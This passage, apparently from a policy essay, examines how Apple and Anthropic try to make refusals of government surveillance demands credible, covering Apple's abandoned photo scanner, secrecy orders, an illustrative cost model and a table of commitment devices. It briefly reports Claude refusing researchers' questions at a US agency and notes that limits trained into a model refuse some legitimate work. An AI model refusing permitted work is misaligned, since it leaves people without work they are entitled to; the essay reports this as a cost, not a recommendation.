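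Apple also wrote that it had faced government demands for changes that degrade privacy and had "steadfastly refused" them. That is a fair description of San Bernardino, but arguably not of Apple's decision to move Chinese customers' iCloud keys three years before it made the statement.

In October, fourteen computer scientists and security specialists published a review of the plan, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). One of them, Susan Landau, had testified to Congress during the San Bernardino dispute. They argued that the design could not support Apple's promise because Apple could change each safeguard. It could stop requiring two governments, accept a list that Russia and Belarus had both submitted, or lower the threshold from 30. It could also extend the scanner beyond abuse images by changing its policy, and beyond photos by updating its software.

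Secrecy made this worse. Possessing the original images is a crime in most countries, so almost nobody can check what the hashes represent. The auditors Apple proposed could have confirmed that it combined the organisations' lists correctly, but they would still have had to trust the organisations about what the lists contained.

Abelson and colleagues cited the precedent of Green Dam, software that China required PC makers to install from 2009. Officials advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

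They concluded that firms running such scanners "will eventually have to comply" with countries where they have large sales or employ staff. Their evidence was that Apple had moved Chinese iCloud data and, in September 2021, only a month after its promise about the scanner, had removed a voting app linked to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Neither concession involved writing surveillance software, which Apple had refused to do for the FBI, so "will" seems too strong. But their argument doesn't depend on that word, because once Apple had installed the scanner, a government could have asked it to add entries to a list instead of writing a new tool, and Apple's rule against building new means of access would not have covered that.

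Apple had a reasonable defence. It already held the keys to most customers' iCloud photos, so a government could have ordered it to search them on its servers, and the new system would have shown Apple less than that kind of search. The critics were more worried about the rest of the phone, because a small change would let the same software search photos and notes that the owner had never uploaded.

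### Why Apple abandoned the plan

Apple paused its plan to detect child abuse images in iCloud as criticism grew, which frustrated child safety campaigners, The Stack reported. In August 2023 Sarah Gardner, who ran the campaign group Heat Initiative, wrote to Tim Cook asking Apple to return to its original intention. She believed the plan had shown that privacy and child safety could coexist, and that it would have removed millions of abuse images from iCloud.

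Erik Neuenschwander, the engineer who had told the court in 2016 that the FBI's tool could be moved to other phones, gave Apple's reply. The company had concluded that it could not, in practice, build the scanner without eventually putting its users' security and privacy at risk (Apple, 2023). He gave three main reasons. Scanning would give data thieves new openings to exploit. A search for one kind of content could lead to searches for others, such as political activity, and users could not be sure that this had not happened. And a system built for one government might have to be adapted for others.

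The second reason is close to what the critics had said. In 2021 Apple had answered the same worry by pointing to its design and its promise. Neuenschwander conceded that customers could not have told whether Apple was keeping that promise, but he did not write that Apple would have broken it.

After dropping the scanner, Apple kept a feature that examines images on phones and warns children about nude pictures they receive or try to send, without giving Apple access to them. Unlike the scanner, this feature has no list of forbidden images that a government could try to add to, and no channel to the authorities. A software update could presumably make it report to someone too, so the distinction also depends partly on Apple's restraint. Dropping the scanner harmed the children shown in the forbidden images, since copies it might have found stayed in people's accounts.

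### An illustrative model

The critics' point about large markets can be written as a simple rule. This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a firm refuses a demand when

s × V < C + k × q × D

where:

- *s* is the chance that the government carries out its threat;
- *V* is the value of the market the firm would lose;
- *C* is the direct cost of complying, including engineering work and lost trust;
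- *k* is the number of other governments watching;
- *q* is the added chance that each of them makes the same demand because the firm gave in;
- *D* is the cost of each copied demand.

The left side is what the firm expects to lose by refusing, and the right side is what it expects to lose by complying. If *s* is 0.5, *C* is 1, *k* is 8, *q* is 0.25 and *D* is 3, the firm expects to lose 1 + 8 × 0.25 × 3, or 7, by complying. If the market is worth 10, it expects to lose 5 by refusing, so it refuses. If the market is worth 60, it expects to lose 30 by refusing, so it complies. The firm applies the same rule both times, though someone who saw only the two decisions might call it a hypocrite.

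The firm is consistent, but its limit isn't credible, because governments can learn how large a loss makes it give in. With these numbers, the firm gives in whenever the market is worth more than 14. A government whose market is worth only 10 can still succeed by making its threat more believable, for example by passing a law with automatic penalties. If that raises *s* to 0.8, refusing costs 8 and the firm complies. A government can also threaten more than its own purchases, as the Pentagon did when it endangered Anthropic's sales to other customers. But a firm that thinks a threat is probably a bluff can refuse even a government with a very large market, since refusing costs only 6 when *V* is 60 and *s* is 0.1.

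Secrecy lowers the right side because other governments can't copy a concession they don't know about. If a secret order cuts *q* to 0.05, complying costs only 2.2, and the firm now gives in to the government whose market is worth 10. The right side would also fall if a scanner were already on every phone. Other governments would ask to use it whatever the firm told the first one, so refusing the first would do less to deter the rest.

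The model can represent a firm that would never give in by making *C* unlimited, though believers in red lines will object to treating a conviction as one more cost. Outsiders can't see *C* and can only infer it from refusals that badly hurt the firm. Apple's refusal in India is weak evidence, since the government dropped its order within days. Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence, because the Pentagon carried out its threat and the company kept its limits afterwards. Even so, Anthropic may have expected the Pentagon to back down, and the penalty was partly offset. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that contractors became cautious about Claude while public use surged.

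### Comparing commitment devices

In this model, a commitment device works by raising *C*, the cost of complying. For the firm to refuse in the market worth 60, *C* would have to rise from 1 to more than 24, or complying would have to become impossible. The firms in these disputes have tried six ways to do one or the other.

| Device | What it costs the firm | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Technical incapacity | Services that need access to customers' data, such as restoring lost accounts | A government orders a redesign, or the firm changes the next version |
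| Public red line | Penalties from governments that want it gone | The firm rewrites it or crosses it in secret |
| Contract terms | Customers who won't sign | The customer breaks them unseen or forces a renegotiation |
| Limits trained into a model | Refusals of legitimate work | Someone retrains the model |
| Withdrawal | Sales, and often the remaining users' protection | The government is satisfied with the result, or the firm comes back |
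| Disclosure of demands | The goodwill of officials | The law forbids it |

**Technical incapacity** is the strongest of these while it lasts, because it doesn't depend on managers' courage when an order arrives. A firm has to choose it early, before it knows which customers will lose their data by forgetting a password. The firm can also undo it with a software update, and a British notice can require an operator to remove protection that it applied itself. Scanning photos on the phone before encrypting them gets around the incapacity but leaves the encryption intact, so a firm could truthfully say that it still can't decrypt anything.

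AI developers can rarely make a refusal credible by making themselves unable to comply, because they can retrain any model they still hold. If they hand over the weights, they only lose the ability to enforce their limits.

A public red line is easy to announce, so its value depends on how embarrassing it would be to cross. Plain wording helps. Apple has said that it has never built "a backdoor or master key to any of our products" and "never will", according to Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide*. A single proven exception would contradict that. Google's statement that it had "no plans" for search in China, by contrast, left it free to launch there later.

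A firm that refuses a government demand can be penalized long before any court decides whether the penalty was lawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Judge Lin found Anthropic's penalty in the California case to be "unlawful retaliation". She ruled six months after Hegseth announced it. According to MeriTalk, the former officials supporting Anthropic warned that the appeals court's ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". They also said the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. If so, making something the government wants did not protect Anthropic from the penalty, though it may yet give the Pentagon a reason to settle.

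**Contract terms** can draw fine distinctions, such as allowing surveillance of foreigners and forbidding it for Americans, but the supplier may never learn that the customer has broken them. **Limits trained into a model** work whether or not the customer agrees, but they are less precise. A list of phone numbers sent for analysis may not show whose they are, so the model either helps with some forbidden work or refuses some that the contract allows.

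The D.C. Circuit has made trained limits riskier for suppliers. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government showed Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and argued that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The court found the concern reasonable, although Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A supplier may conclude from the ruling that the safest model to sell to the Pentagon is one that never refuses. Moving a limit from the model to the contract would not remove the risk, though, because the court also cited Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would violate its terms.

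**Withdrawal** is credible when the firm has already withdrawn from another market, or when it would lose enough by leaving that announcing the move shows it is serious, as when BlackBerry said it would leave Pakistan. The threat works only if the government would miss the service, which was true of iMessage in the United Kingdom but not of the optional encryption setting.

Unlike the rest, **disclosure of demands** lets other people punish the firm or the government. Customers who know about an order can move their files elsewhere. Other governments can object, as the United States did on Apple's behalf, and campaign groups can go to court. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* says that the group and three other claimants, including Liberty, filed their complaint in March 2025, a month after the leak about Apple's notice. They would have had little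 basis for a complaint without the leak.

### Secrecy orders

A secrecy order weakens several of the devices that make a refusal credible. It stops the firm from disclosing the demand, and it keeps the public from knowing if the firm crosses its own red line. The British government went further in Apple's first case, telling the tribunal that the claim's existence must stay secret and that the public daily list of hearings should not show it, according to Carmichael and colleagues. The tribunal listed a hearing but left out the parties' names until it had ruled on secrecy.

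The hearing in September 2026 had a public part, a private part that excluded the campaign groups, and a closed part that also excluded Apple. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the interests of those excluded. The judges wrote two further judgments that they will not publish. Official confirmation that the notice existed came 22 months after the Home Office gave it to Apple.

Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a criminal who knows exactly which data the police can read will use something else. But secrecy about a capability that covers everyone is different from secrecy about a particular suspect, and it removes the pressures that would make a firm's refusal believable.

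Withdrawal remains more credible under secrecy than the other devices, because customers can see that a feature has gone even if the firm can't tell them why. Technical incapacity also remains credible, as long as the firm doesn't secretly change the software. Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of its scanning list to make that kind of change visible. If Apple had altered the list for one country, a customer there could have seen that the fingerprint on her phone differed from the published one. She would not have learned what Apple had added, and the check would have worked only if the phone displayed the true fingerprint.

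### When the firm changes its own policy

Most limits fail because the firm changes its policy, perhaps for good reasons, rather than because of a secret order. Apple revised its answer about the scanner within weeks, and it had reworded its statement about locked iPhones before the San Bernardino case. Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for Claude Gov and later gave up most of the remaining restrictions.

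A firm that could never revise a limit would be stuck with its mistakes. Apple was probably right to drop the scanner, although this disappointed people who had believed its announcement. Outsiders have difficulty telling a revision like that from giving in to government pressure, since the firm will describe both as improvements.

Besides stating in advance what would change its mind, a firm could keep old versions of its policy public and promise a delay before any change. Suppose an AI developer promises ordinary customers in their contracts that it will give 90 days' notice before removing any limit on military use. A government that demands an immediate change then has to wait or make the developer break its contracts, and employees and customers have three months to object. The delay would do the developer little harm in normal times, but in a crisis the government might treat the notice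 period as one more restriction to penalise, and a secrecy order could forbid the notice altogether.
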